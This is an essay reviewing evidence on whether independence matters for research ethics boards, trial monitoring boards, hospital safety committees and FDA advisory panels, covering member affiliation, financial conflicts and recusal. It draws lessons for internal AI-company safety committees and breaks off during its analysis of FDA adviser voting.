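# Does the independence of oversight committees matter? Evidence from research ethics and hospital safety, applied to AI companies

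## Three kinds of oversight committee and what independence means for them

An oversight committee reviews work that other people in its institution want to carry out, and can stop it, change it or at least advise on it. Medicine has three long-established kinds. Ethics boards review research on human subjects before it starts, safety boards monitor clinical trials while they run, and hospital committees oversee the safety of ordinary care. In all three cases, the institution that wants the work to go ahead usually also sets up the committee, picks its members and pays for it. The same is true when an AI company asks an internal committee whether a model is safe to release.

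The usual answer is to make the committee independent. People use "independent" to mean several things, and we need to know what a committee does to tell which kinds of independence it has.

### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Other countries call it a research ethics committee. IRBs became a national requirement after a series of research scandals. In the best known, the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to follow the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The current regulations, known as the Common Rule, date from 1991 and had a major revision in 2017, according to the US health department (HHS, 2024).

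The membership rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46.107) requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. At least one member must have no employment or other standing tie to the institution, and must not be an immediate family member of anyone who does. A member with a "conflicting interest" in a project may not take part in reviewing it, except to give information the board asks for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has a parallel rule in the same code, with the same clauses on affiliation and conflicting interests.

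Only one outsider is required, and the quorum rule weakens that requirement further. A board can vote when a majority of its members is present, including a non-scientist, even if the outsider is absent. On a board of fifteen with a single outside member, fourteen employees can lawfully approve a colleague's study without the outsider.

IRB members read the study plan, the background research and the consent form for participants. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and they can later suspend or end it if it breaks their conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. A hold is a decision that work may not proceed until someone resolves a concern. An IRB's hold binds the institution, whose officials may not approve a study without the board's approval, though they may block one that the board has approved. Approval takes a majority of the members present. For some low-risk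 studies, the chair or one experienced member can approve alone, but only the full board can refuse a study.

### Data safety monitoring boards

A data safety monitoring board (DSMB), also called a data monitoring committee, is a group of experts that reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor is the organization that pays for the trial and is responsible for it.

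Early randomised trials usually had no such board. The investigators, the funder or a steering committee chosen by the funder watched the results, which were often widely known (Ellenberg, 2012, *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*). In 1967 an outside advisory group proposed a formal monitoring committee to what was then the National Heart Institute, in what is now called the Greenberg Report. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) summarises the reasoning: somebody has to look at the accumulating results to keep participants safe, and people closely involved in a trial may not be fully objective about what they see. The claim about objectivity is a plausible assumption rather than a measured finding.

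The same FDA guidance is still current, since its intended replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), was still a draft in mid-2026. The current guidance describes boards of as few as three people, mostly clinicians, with at least one biostatistician and sometimes an ethicist or someone who has the disease under study. The trial's investigators should not sit on the board. Members see interim data, the results of a trial still running, broken down by treatment group. The sponsor normally sees only pooled figures and information about things like recruitment and drop-out. Meetings are divided the same way, into an open session and a closed session that the sponsor and investigators do not attend.

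A DSMB therefore knows far more about a trial's results than an IRB does, but has far less power to act on them. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers the charters of 13 boards, all of which made the board an advisory body. The sample is small and the charters were hard to get (18 requests to Covid-19 trial authors produced four charters), so it is weak evidence of how common other arrangements are. But the FDA guidance describes the same division of roles. Boards do at least give advice regularly. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* examined 44 large trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that 91 percent of board meetings ended in a recommendation.

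### Hospital committees

Hospitals have two committees that are easy to confuse. The board quality committee belongs to the hospital's governing board and oversees quality of care and patient safety. The patient-safety committee consists of the hospital's own staff and managers and reviews incidents and safety measures.

The first kind of committee, made up of hospital board members, grew out of a legal duty. US federal rules make the governing body "legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital" (eCFR, *Condition of participation*, 2021). In 2003 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the public insurance programmes, required hospitals to maintain a programme for assessing and improving quality (*Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation*, 2003). The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) makes the governing body, the medical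 staff and the administrators all accountable for that programme. Many boards delegate the work to a committee of their own members, which meets regularly to review quality and safety indicators and can set goals for the hospital or tie executives' evaluations to the results. English hospital boards have a similar duty, and *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* (Millar, Freeman and Mannion, 2015) reports recent doubts about whether they can carry it out.

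Florida law has required each hospital to appoint a patient-safety committee since 2003 (legislative history in Florida House of Representatives, *Patient safety*). The committee must promote patient safety, evaluate the safety measures in use and help carry out the hospital's safety plan, and at least one member must neither work for the hospital nor practise in it (Florida Senate, *Patient safety*, 2025). The IRB rule also requires at least one outsider. The Florida provision does not include stopping a procedure or closing a ward among the committee's tasks.

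### The five parts of independence

The independence of any of these committees has at least five parts: its members' affiliations, their financial interests, who appoints and pays the committee, who controls its information, and what authority it has.

Affiliation, the part of independence that the IRB rule counts, comes in degrees. The board for a University of Michigan trial of genetic testing had two internal members and three from medical centres elsewhere, according to the trial's protocol, *The Michigan Genetic Hereditary Testing (MiGHT) study's innovative approaches*. Choosing more distant members tends to reduce a board's expertise because, as Ellenberg points out, the more a scientist knows about a field, the more likely they are to have some connection with any given study in it.

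A member's financial interests are separate from where they work. A professor at a distant university can own shares in the company whose drug is on trial, while a salaried hospital nurse can have no stake in it. A conflict of interest is any secondary interest, financial or not, that could unduly influence a member's judgement. Money is the most visible source, but the IRB members and staff interviewed for Klitzman's *Members of the Same Club* (2011) also described wanting to help colleagues or competing with them. Klitzman adds that many conflicts that seem non-financial are indirectly financial, because the money goes to a colleague or the institution.

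The way a committee is appointed and paid can undercut both of these. A sponsor normally chooses the DSMB that will judge its trial. A commercial IRB is run as a business outside the research institution. Even if none of its members has ties to the investigators, it still depends on review fees, usually paid by the sponsor.

Independence also depends on information, because a committee can judge only what it sees, and somebody else often prepares that. Ten of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues read gave the board access to unmasked data, in which members can tell which patients received which treatment. One charter, for a commercial cancer trial, confined the board to masked data and gave it no right to ask for more. Who attends the meetings also matters here. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that in government-funded trials a non-voting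 representative of the sponsor often sits on the board.

An IRB's refusal is binding, while some committees can only give advice, and other arrangements fall in between. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)* is the protocol for a Dutch trial on bowel disease in teenagers. It allowed the sponsor to depart from the DSMB's advice, but the sponsor then had to send that advice to the ethics committee and explain why it was not following it fully.

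A committee can have some parts of independence and lack others, as one French trial shows. Its protocol, *Valproic Acid as an Adjuvant Treatment for Generalized Convulsive Status Epilepticus*, describes a DSMB of three specialists who had no involvement in the trial and had full access to the raw data. The board was strong on separation from the investigators and on information. But the sponsor set it up, the board worked under the sponsor's procedures, and the sponsor "retained all decision-making authority". A typical university IRB is close to the reverse, because most of its members are university employees but it can veto a study. Readers learn very little from hearing that either committee is or isn't "independent" unless they are told which part is meant.

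### What it would mean for independence to matter

Independence could matter in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A more independent committee might refuse or alter work that a less independent one would have allowed. Independence could also reduce harm, or raise public trust in the institution.

Different decisions do not guarantee less harm, because a committee can also hold up safe and useful work. Trust can rise while decisions stay the same. The Inspector General's review, for instance, found that the presence of NIH staff in closed meetings diminished the appearance of independence, but left open whether any board gave different advice because of it. Harm is the outcome people care about most and the hardest to study, because serious injuries are so rare that a researcher would need to study a great many committees to see a difference between two kinds.

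The evidence on these questions varies a good deal in strength. A reasonable ranking of the evidence on whether independence *caused* a difference is as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. Randomised experiments. Chance decides which committee, or which kind of member, judges a case, so the groups should differ in nothing else that matters. Institutions seldom submit real approvals to a lottery, and experimenters may have to use invented cases, where nothing is at stake for the people deciding.
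2. Recorded votes. When insiders and outsiders vote on the same proposal, they have the same file in front of them, which rules out many other explanations. They have also just talked to each other, so an outsider who changed everybody's mind will leave no trace in the count. US rules make such studies difficult, since an IRB's minutes must give the number of votes for and against but need not say who cast them.
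3. Comparisons of institutions, or of the same institution before and after a change.
4. Surveys. They can reach many people, and they record what those people say they think or do.
5. Interviews. Klitzman spoke for two hours each with 46 people from 34 institutions. One IRB co-chair compared the mood when an investigator came to explain a study to a locker room. Testimony like this can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to ask about in a survey. It cannot show how often the thing happens, or whether any study got through because of it, and Klitzman presents the work as a way to generate hypotheses.
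6. Single cases. A scandal proves that something can happen. It rarely proves why: whether an adviser's shareholding swayed a particular judgement "can never be proven one way or the other", as Ellenberg puts it.

The order is not rigid. A careful comparison of hospitals can provide better evidence than a small experiment with students, and interviews may be the best source for learning *how* influence operates.

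### Why a correlation does not settle the question

Comparisons of institutions are appealing because they involve real committees and real patients, but selection can bias them. Institutions that choose an independent committee, or any committee, probably differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences may produce the result.

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 490 US hospitals in a 2009 study whose figures appear in *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review. Hospitals with a board quality committee had a mortality score of 6.2, adjusted for patients' risk, against 7.9 for hospitals without one. That is about a fifth lower, which would be a large effect if the committees caused it.

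But the same survey found similar gaps in mortality for other board practices. Hospitals whose boards had a specific item on quality in their meetings scored 6.5, against 8.6 for the others. The figures were 6.6 and 7.9 for boards that set strategic goals for quality, and 6.6 and 7.6 for those that linked executives' evaluations to quality and safety. The same hospitals may well do all of these things. If so, the gaps could all reflect one underlying difference, such as good management or enough money to pay for it. Hospitals whose boards received reports on corrective action after adverse events did no better than the others (7.0 against 6.6, not a significant difference). That is slight evidence against the idea that well-run hospitals adopt every practice, but it doesn't show that the committee caused the lower mortality.

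Selection can also make oversight look harmful. The FDA recommends a DSMB for trials that compare death rates, and advises sponsors to consider one when the patients are fragile or the treatment may be seriously toxic. Anyone who compared trials with and without a DSMB would very likely find more deaths in the trials that had one, but that would be no reason to blame the boards. The same problem arises when a hospital creates a safety committee after a disaster.

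Investigators sometimes choose which IRB reviews their study. Klitzman's interviewees described "IRB shopping", in which investigators with industry funding look for a sympathetic board. If the doubtful studies go to lenient boards, strict boards see mostly sound ones, and both may approve the same share of the studies they receive despite having very different standards.

Comparisons are better when institutions don't choose whether to include outsiders. Florida's law required every hospital in the state to have an outsider on its patient-safety committee. Comparing how Florida's hospitals changed with how hospitals changed over the same years in a state without such a law would give better evidence about the effect of outsiders than any comparison between hospitals that chose to include one and hospitals that did not. Even that evidence would be imperfect, because the law also required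 a safety plan and a patient safety officer, and their effects would be mixed with the outsider's.

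## Choosing members: colleagues, employees and outsiders

Anyone who sets up an oversight committee has to decide how many of its members should work for the institution. Insiders understand the work and can easily find out more about it, but outsiders have less to lose by objecting. Under US rules, an IRB needs only one outside member. One public funder of clinical trials in the UK wants outsiders to hold three quarters of the seats on the committees that supervise its trials.

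No experiment seems to have varied the share of outsiders on an oversight committee and measured what the committee decided. Researchers have instead interviewed insiders about the pressures they feel, recorded meetings, and asked outsiders how the other members treat them. This work gives good reason to stop people with a stake in a project from deciding whether it goes ahead, but much weaker reason to think that one outsider on a board of colleagues will change what the board approves.

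### Judging a colleague's work

For the interviews in "Members of the Same Club", Klitzman approached the leaders of 60 IRBs, taking every fourth institution among the 240 with the most NIH funding. People at 34 of the IRBs agreed to talk. Of the 46 interviewees, 28 were chairs or co-chairs and only one was a community member, meaning a member from outside the institution. So most of the study's evidence comes from insiders describing themselves and each other.

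Interviewees described wanting both to help colleagues and to compete with them. Klitzman doubts that these motives cancel out, because a board may lean one way at any given time. Even if they did cancel out on average, the board would still make mistakes in individual cases, such as approving a friend's risky study too readily or delaying a rival's safe one.

The phrase about the club comes from the co-chair who compared a meeting to a locker room. She thought a regional board might be stricter with investigators because it would have no personal ties to them. She also wondered how far being colleagues affected "our ability to protect subjects", a question that neither she nor Klitzman answers.

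Another account from the same board suggests the opposite. One member belonged to a research group whose studies the board reviewed. The board was "pretty tough" on them, and when he tried to defend the work, the discussion went against him. His explanations were still useful, because the research exposed healthy people to a drug and seemed "a little crazy" at first glance.

Rank can matter as much as friendship. On a different board, a resident (a doctor still in training) told the senior doctors in his department what was wrong with their protocols. The board told him that he could recuse himself, since his department might not like a resident "rattling cages". He felt fine about it. Nothing in the story suggests that he was lenient, but a more timid resident might have kept quiet for fear of how the department would react. An engineer on an AI company's safety committee could be in the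 same position when a senior manager wants a model released, though that is an inference from one anecdote.

Klitzman did not watch any meetings or read any board's records, and the 26 institutions that did not take part may have had more or fewer conflicts of interest to hide. The interviewees also found conflicts easier to see in other people's boards than in their own. Almost all of them thought commercial IRBs had a financial conflict of interest.

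Evidence from animal ethics committees offers some support. The review *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes interviews with 28 committee members at four universities in western Canada, which found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests. This is again testimony, but from a different set of committees.

### How far outside the outsiders are

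Adding outsiders is the obvious remedy, but the people who fill the outside seat are often fairly close to the institution. The US rules define them only by their lack of affiliation with it, and Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues point out in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles* that no guidance or policy covers how boards should select them. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), a second paper from the same 46 interviews, reports that boards tend to find them by word of mouth. Many are retired professionals. One community member had been the IRB's administrator and now managed the office of a research company whose protocols that IRB reviewed.

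In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining an IRB as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist, some of them at the same institution. He joined after talking with his own doctor, who then headed the board. He was clearly well qualified, but he had closer ties to the institution than most people would expect of a member who represents the public.

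A more serious difficulty with the research is that most studies group outsiders with non-scientists, as Klitzman complains, and one person can fill both seats on an IRB. If such a member struggles to influence a review, we can't tell whether the cause is being an outsider or lacking scientific training. An AI company might well invite a safety researcher from another organisation, who would be both an outsider and an expert. The US studies contain very little about such people.

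### What community members do in meetings

The best evidence on behaviour comes from recordings. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) observed and taped 17 IRB panel meetings at large US medical centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. An IRB typically assigns each study to a primary reviewer, who examines it closely and presents it to the other members. Sometimes it also assigns a second or third reviewer.

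Community members were seldom primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those positions. They were much more active when they had no assigned role, and then focused on what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that these members provided a non-scientist's view of the study under review more than they represented a community.

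*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) reports on IRB meetings at eight of the 25 US medical centres with the most NIH funding. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed a great deal to the discussion of a study, and everyone else contributed little. A community member who speaks up without an assigned role may therefore stand out mainly because other members without one are so quiet. Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might do the job equally well. For someone choosing members, it is more useful to know that influence over the discussion seems to go with being chair or primary reviewer, and that community members seldom get either role.

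Both findings concern who talks, and a member can talk a lot without changing a decision. But there is some testimony that outsiders do change decisions. An interviewee told Klitzman that their board gave extra weight to community members' opinions on whether to postpone a study or just ask for minor revisions, and that it would postpone a study if the consent form was unclear. So a lay member can get a study postponed, at least over the wording of a consent form, though how often this happens is unknown.

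Surveys suggest that lay members of IRBs see work on consent forms as their main job. *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members* (Sengupta and Lo, 2003) reports that 94 percent of 32 lay members from 11 IRBs said their main contribution was to simplify consent forms. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008), nearly three quarters of the non-scientists surveyed thought that reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. A committee that judges AI models has no consent form to review, so its lay members may have no close equivalent to this task.

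The surveys also help explain why these members hold back on other subjects. In Sengupta and Lo's sample, 88 percent had at some time felt intimidated or disrespected by the board's scientists, even though 72 percent held advanced degrees, and 78 percent wanted more education for the role. Yet 94 percent described their experience as positive, according to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*. Both findings can be true if the slights were occasional. But the members had served for 8.4 years on average, and Klitzman suspects that many others leave much earlier because they feel ill prepared or overwhelmed. If so, a survey of those who stayed will understate the problem.

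Klitzman also summarises several related studies. Anderson's 2006 interviews with 16 members from 11 institutions found that they were unclear whom they represented and thought the rest of the board should respect them more. Porter, writing in the 1980s, found that such members saw themselves in various roles and considered assertiveness an ideal trait for the job, which may suggest that membership alone did not ensure they were heard.

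Non-scientists are evidently not always outranked. A 2023 review, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, says that the 28 non-scientists on the NIH's own boards reported contributing actively to decisions and being listened to by other members.

All these answers are self-descriptions, and some evidence suggests they can mislead. Rothstein and Phuong's 2007 survey, again in Klitzman's summary, found that unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses on IRBs to say that protecting confidentiality was very important to them. Yet when Lidz and colleagues recorded meetings, community members assigned to review a study were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch. Committee members said they searched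 thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but transcripts and application documents showed that committees considered alternatives only sporadically. When a survey and a recording disagree about behaviour, it is sensible to trust the recording.

### Distance against expertise

The argument for insiders is that they have expertise, know local conditions and have access to information. One board in Klitzman's interviews couldn't use a cardiologist as a reviewer because he consulted for "all the companies", and without him nobody on the committee had the expertise. Another learned of an investigator's major conflict of interest only because it shared an office with the grants department. A board of outsiders would probably have missed the conflict.

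A committee can get many of these advantages by letting insiders explain the work without letting them decide on it. The member who defended his research group's studies gave the board knowledge it needed, and the board was still tough on those studies. Outsiders can also have expertise, so the most useful evidence for an AI company may come from UK trial steering committees, where many of the outsiders are experts.

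A trial steering committee supervises a clinical trial and decides what to do about the DSMB's recommendations. It includes the chief investigator, who leads the trial, and members from outside the trial. Daykin, Selman and colleagues (2016), in *What are the roles and valued attributes of a Trial Steering Committee?*, observed a steering committee meeting for each of eight trials and held 65 interviews with 51 people. They chose trials in difficulty, for instance because too few patients were joining. The sample is therefore unrepresentative, but independence ought to matter most in trials like these.

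The clearest testimony came from the chief investigator of a trial of psychological therapy that had stopped recruiting early. "I would have done anything to not have the trial stopped," she said, and added that stopping had been correct. An investigator has little reason to invent this, so it is more persuasive than a general statement that independence is valuable. But she is one person looking back on one trial, and she was running it. An employee of the same university with no part in the trial might have seen that it had to stop. Her account is good evidence for keeping a project's leaders from having the final say, but not for excluding all employees from the committee.

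The outsiders on these committees also contributed expertise. A statistician on one trial recalled that an independent member, who had worked on a trial that used text messages, had given "great input" on getting more questionnaires back, although the chief investigator of the same trial thought the process was largely rubber-stamping. An outsider who has run a similar project elsewhere may know things the insiders do not.

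Nearly everyone agreed that independence was valuable, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some funders ruled out anyone from an institution that employed a member of the trial team or recruited patients for the trial. On one trial, this rule forced out an independent member who had made many of the good suggestions about recruitment, because he had changed jobs. The chief investigator protested that he still didn't know the man and that the man's expertise hadn't changed. Another interviewee had lost his seat on a data monitoring committee after moving to an institution where one of the minor grant holders worked. He warned that such strict rules would leave committees with members who came from outside the field or weren't very good.

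Some interviewees thought that frequent collaboration with the trial team threatened independence more than a shared employer did. This is plausible, particularly in a small field where, as one of them put it, "everyone's interconnected in some way". A director at one funding body still considered the employer the key test. That test is practical because anybody can check who a member's employer is. Closeness is harder to establish because it is a matter of judgement, and the people judging it may be close to each other too.

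*Exploring the role and function of trial steering committees* (Harman, Conroy and colleagues, 2015) reports the views of a panel of seven experts, who judged independence by whether a member might appear to be swayed by the people running, funding or sponsoring the trial. They wanted independent members to come from outside the sponsor's institution and the unit managing the trial. But they thought that excluding anyone who shared an employer with an investigator or a recruiting hospital should be desirable, not mandatory. They also suggested that prospective members ask themselves how the arrangement would work if things went wrong. This is expert opinion, and it isn't surprising that the experts favoured the looser rule, since they sit on such committees themselves and have to find members for them.

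Members who start out independent may not stay that way. Funders told Daykin and colleagues that steering committees sometimes "go native", meaning that the outsiders come to see themselves as supporters of the trial's researchers. Daykin and colleagues saw no obvious example, but they watched only one steering committee meeting per trial, and a gradual change of loyalty would be hard to spot in a single meeting. Fixed terms would be a simple precaution, but it is unknown whether they would help, and they would remove members just as they had learned the work.

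### One outsider, several outsiders or an outside chair

Outsiders are usually a small minority. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen et al., 2012) examined animal research committees at 21 US institutions. The average committee had 23 members, of whom roughly two (about 10 percent) were unaffiliated with the institution and two thirds were animal researchers.

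There are good reasons to expect a lone outsider to have trouble. *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees* (Tjärnström et al., 2018) cites research on groups suggesting that people find it easier to stick to an opinion when they feel less alone in it, and that disagreeing with an otherwise united group can cause distress. It also reports that the lay members who speak for animals appear to hold different views from the scientists and are the least content with the process. None of this measures the effect of adding a second or third outsider. The NIH boards, where non-scientists felt heard, had an average of two non-scientists each, but some of them had ties to the NIH, and NIH boards may differ from university boards in many other ways.

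Several bodies have recommended or required more outsiders anyway. The National Academies record that two US bodies wanted members of the public to make up at least a quarter of an IRB. The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, the funder mentioned at the start, requires a 75 percent majority of independent members on steering committees. Harman and colleagues' panel preferred a more flexible rule, under which a committee has an independent chair and at least two other independent members, and makes no decision unless the independent members present outnumber the insiders who can vote. That would at least prevent a committee from voting while its only outsider is absent, which the US quorum rule allows. None of these proposals or requirements comes with a comparison of decisions before and after.

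The closest thing to a test of a bloc of outsiders comes from research grants. Treem, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, describe an exercise at the University of California, Irvine, in which two panels discussed the same four grant proposals. One panel had seven reviewers, all affiliated with the university. The other had four affiliated reviewers and four from outside, with two more outsiders on the telephone. The mixed panel lowered its scores for three of the proposals, and the insiders' panel lowered its score for the fourth. Neither panel scored any proposal well enough for it to win funding. The exercise is weak evidence that a bloc of outsiders makes a panel tougher, because only scientists argued for changing the scores, different scientists sat on each panel, and four cases are too few to rule out chance.

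In a larger comparison from the same exercise, scientists and outsiders scored proposals separately before any discussion. Treem and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' ratings, which is true of the average scores for overall impact (3.21 and 3.28). But the groups disagreed about particular proposals. The correlation between their scores was only 0.28, where 1 would mean that both groups put the proposals in the same order. Including the outsiders' scores would have replaced four of the 19 proposals that went forward to the panels. Scientists also disagree with each other about grants, so some of this disagreement is probably noise. Choosing between grants is also a different task from deciding whether a project is safe.

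Treem and colleagues also describe earlier research at the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US body that funds medical research. Non-scientist reviewers at first gave different scores from scientists, but the two groups' scores converged after a discussion in person. Including the non-scientists still changed the ranking of proposals. A committee that wants to know what its outsiders think would be sensible to collect their judgements in writing before the meeting.

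Another option is to give outsiders their own panel. The University of Utah set up an IRB panel of unaffiliated non-scientists, called Panel C, according to a webinar by CARE-Q (2025). Its stated mission is to advise on research and make it more representative of the state's population. A separate panel should spare its members the awkwardness of contradicting a room full of scientists, but scientists may also find it easier to ignore. There appears to be no study of the panel's effect on approvals.

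If members' influence is tied to their roles, as the recordings by Candilis and colleagues suggest, one outsider as chair might achieve more than several as ordinary members. US committees seldom have an outsider as chair. In Hansen and colleagues' sample, 93 percent of chairs were animal researchers. UK guidance calls for an independent chair, but no study seems to have compared committees that have one with committees chaired by an insider.

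Daykin and colleagues' observations suggest that an outside chair does not guarantee a tough committee. One chair accepted the investigator's optimistic recruitment forecasts without question and skipped agenda items to save time, so key members of the trial team never got to speak. Another set his trial team deadlines for improvement and told the interviewer that he was there as an adviser and critic, not a friend. In the therapy trial that stopped recruiting, the chair was fairly inexperienced, and two seasoned independent members, who she said "couldn't have been better", helped her through the hard decisions.

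## Handling members' financial conflicts: disclosure, recusal or exclusion

Some committee members, whether from inside or outside the institution, may have a financial stake in a decision. A committee can ask members to disclose their financial ties and then let them take part as usual. It can require recusal, so that a member with a conflict of interest withdraws from the discussion, the vote or both. Or it can bar people with such ties from membership. According to the National Academies, most policies combine these remedies by requiring disclosure, prohibiting certain relationships and managing the conflicts that remain.

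Disclosure places very little burden on a committee, while exclusion may remove some of its best experts, so it matters how much conflicts affect decisions. The best evidence comes from recorded votes on new drugs. Advisers whose only ties were to the company selling the drug were more likely to vote for it, but removing everyone with a conflict would seldom have changed the result. A more basic problem with recusal is that it usually relies on members to report their own conflicts.

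### What IRB members do about their own conflicts

Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues have twice asked IRB members how far they follow the federal rule against reviewing a study in which they have a conflict. They surveyed about 575 members at 100 university medical centres in 2005 (Fierce Healthcare, *Review boards conflicts of interest are common*) and put the same questions to nearly 500 members in 2014 (Medical Xpress, *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist*, 2015).

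The *Los Angeles Times* article *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reported that 36 percent of members in the first survey had had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, including research funding, consulting, royalties and shares. The proportion had not changed significantly by 2014, although fewer members were paid to speak for companies (4 percent, down from 14).

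Members handled their conflicts better in 2014 than in 2005. Campbell's team counted members as having a conflict if their board had reviewed a study connected to a company they had ties with, or to one of its competitors. The share of these members who told the board about the conflict rose from 55 to 80 percent, and the share who always left the room during the discussion rose from 38 to 68 percent. But a quarter still said they had voted on such a study, down from about a third.

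The fall in voting was not statistically significant, probably because so few people were in a position to break the rule. Only about 15 percent of the 2005 respondents, roughly 85 people, had been asked to review a study of this kind in the previous year. If the group was about as large in 2014, a fall from a third to a quarter means about seven fewer people voted, which could easily be chance.

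Some of these votes may have been honest mistakes. A member who consults for one company may not think of a rival company's study as a conflict. In 2014, 32 percent of members didn't know whether their board had a policy on conflicts. Better instructions would help prevent such mistakes, but they wouldn't stop a member who knows the rule and ignores it.

The surveys provide much less evidence about whether the conflicts changed any decisions. More than 85 percent of members in 2005 said their colleagues' ties had no influence on them, which is reassuring only if people can tell when they are being influenced. In 2014 Campbell's team also asked whether studies were presented to the board with a bias for or against industry. Eight percent of members said they had noticed a bias in favour of industry, and 14 percent a bias against it. These are impressions, and a member who works with companies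 might mistake fair criticism for hostility. Still, recusing everyone with industry ties would give members who dislike industry a larger share of the vote.

### Why the chairs saw no conflicted votes

Christine Vogeli, Campbell and a colleague also surveyed the chairs of IRBs at 107 medical schools and research hospitals, and Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* compares their answers with those of the members surveyed in 2005. Every chair who had dealt with a member's conflict in the past year said no conflicted member had ever voted. Yet a third of the members with conflicts said they had voted at least once.

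The simplest explanation is that chairs know only what members tell them. In 2005, 45 percent of the members with conflicts had not reported them to their boards. A quarter of the chairs said their board had no defined disclosure process, and only one of those boards required its voting members to disclose anything. About a third of chairs had no written definition of a conflict or didn't know of one, and on some of these boards members decided for themselves whether they had a conflict. Campbell's explanation was that many chairs "have no clue" what their members with industry ties are doing.

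Part of the gap may come from how the surveys worked. Only chairs who had recently handled a conflict answered the question about voting, so they were describing conflicts they knew about. They may also have defined conflicts more narrowly than Campbell's team, which counted ties to competitors. And chairs have a reason not to report that their boards broke federal rules. All this makes their answers a poor measure of compliance.

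An AI company could do more than rely on committee members from its own staff to declare their financial interests, because it already has records of their pay, bonuses and shares. Someone other than the member could check those records before each decision. Outside members would still have to declare their own interests, and the company would have to decide how thoroughly to check those declarations.

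Disclosure might improve a decision even if nobody steps aside. In Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts*, Vogeli argues that a board that knew about a member's ties might ask different questions about a study or listen differently to the member's comments on it. That is plausible, but neither survey tested it.

### How FDA advisers with conflicts voted

IRBs rarely publish how their members voted, but the FDA's advisory committees do. These panels of outside experts advise the agency on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and the agency makes the final decision. The FDA also appoints the members, so the company whose product is under review has much less control over the panel than an AI company would have over an internal committee. Members report their financial interests before each meeting, and the agency can then recuse a member with a conflict or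 grant a waiver that lets the member take part anyway.

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug advisory meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Recusals occurred in about 1 percent of all attendances.

The period also included a small test of disclosure. From January 2002 the FDA required advisers at meetings about specific products to reveal the type and size of their interests, and whether these were in the sponsor or a competitor. Nearly all complied, but the number of advisers with conflicts changed little, and so did the number the agency recused or restricted. Because the new policy didn't require advisers to name the competitor concerned, the share of conflicts for which they did so fell from 54 percent to 1 percent.

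Lurie and colleagues analysed the voting at 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Removing every adviser with a conflict would not have changed any of the outcomes. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only eight, but much of this shift is arithmetic and isn't evidence of bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of its members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to nine, even though everybody agreed. Many of the votes in the study were unanimously in favour.

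A better test is to compare the votes of advisers with and without conflicts at the same meeting, since they all heard the same evidence. Lurie and colleagues did this for the meetings where the vote was split. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) later repeated the analysis with a sample that ran to early 2008 and included medical devices and vaccines. The table shows how likely advisers with a conflict were to vote for the product, relative to advisers without one, so 1.10 means 10 percent more likely. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

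| Adviser's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Oddly, the advisers who leaned towards the product were those with ties to a competitor, who might have gained from voting against it. Advisers with ties to the sponsor showed no such leaning, although Lurie and colleagues had data from only 11 meetings for that finding. They suggest that the FDA may already have screened out the people with the closest ties to the sponsor. They also suggest that any financial tie may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. If that is right, an adviser who sold their shares or gave up consulting would probably still vote the same way.

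In the larger sample, removing advisers with conflicts would have changed the outcome at seven of the 139 meetings where at least one adviser had a conflict. Six of these changes involved a tied vote. The other would have reversed a 9 to 6 vote that the benefits of the flu vaccine FluMist exceeded its risks for a group of young children.

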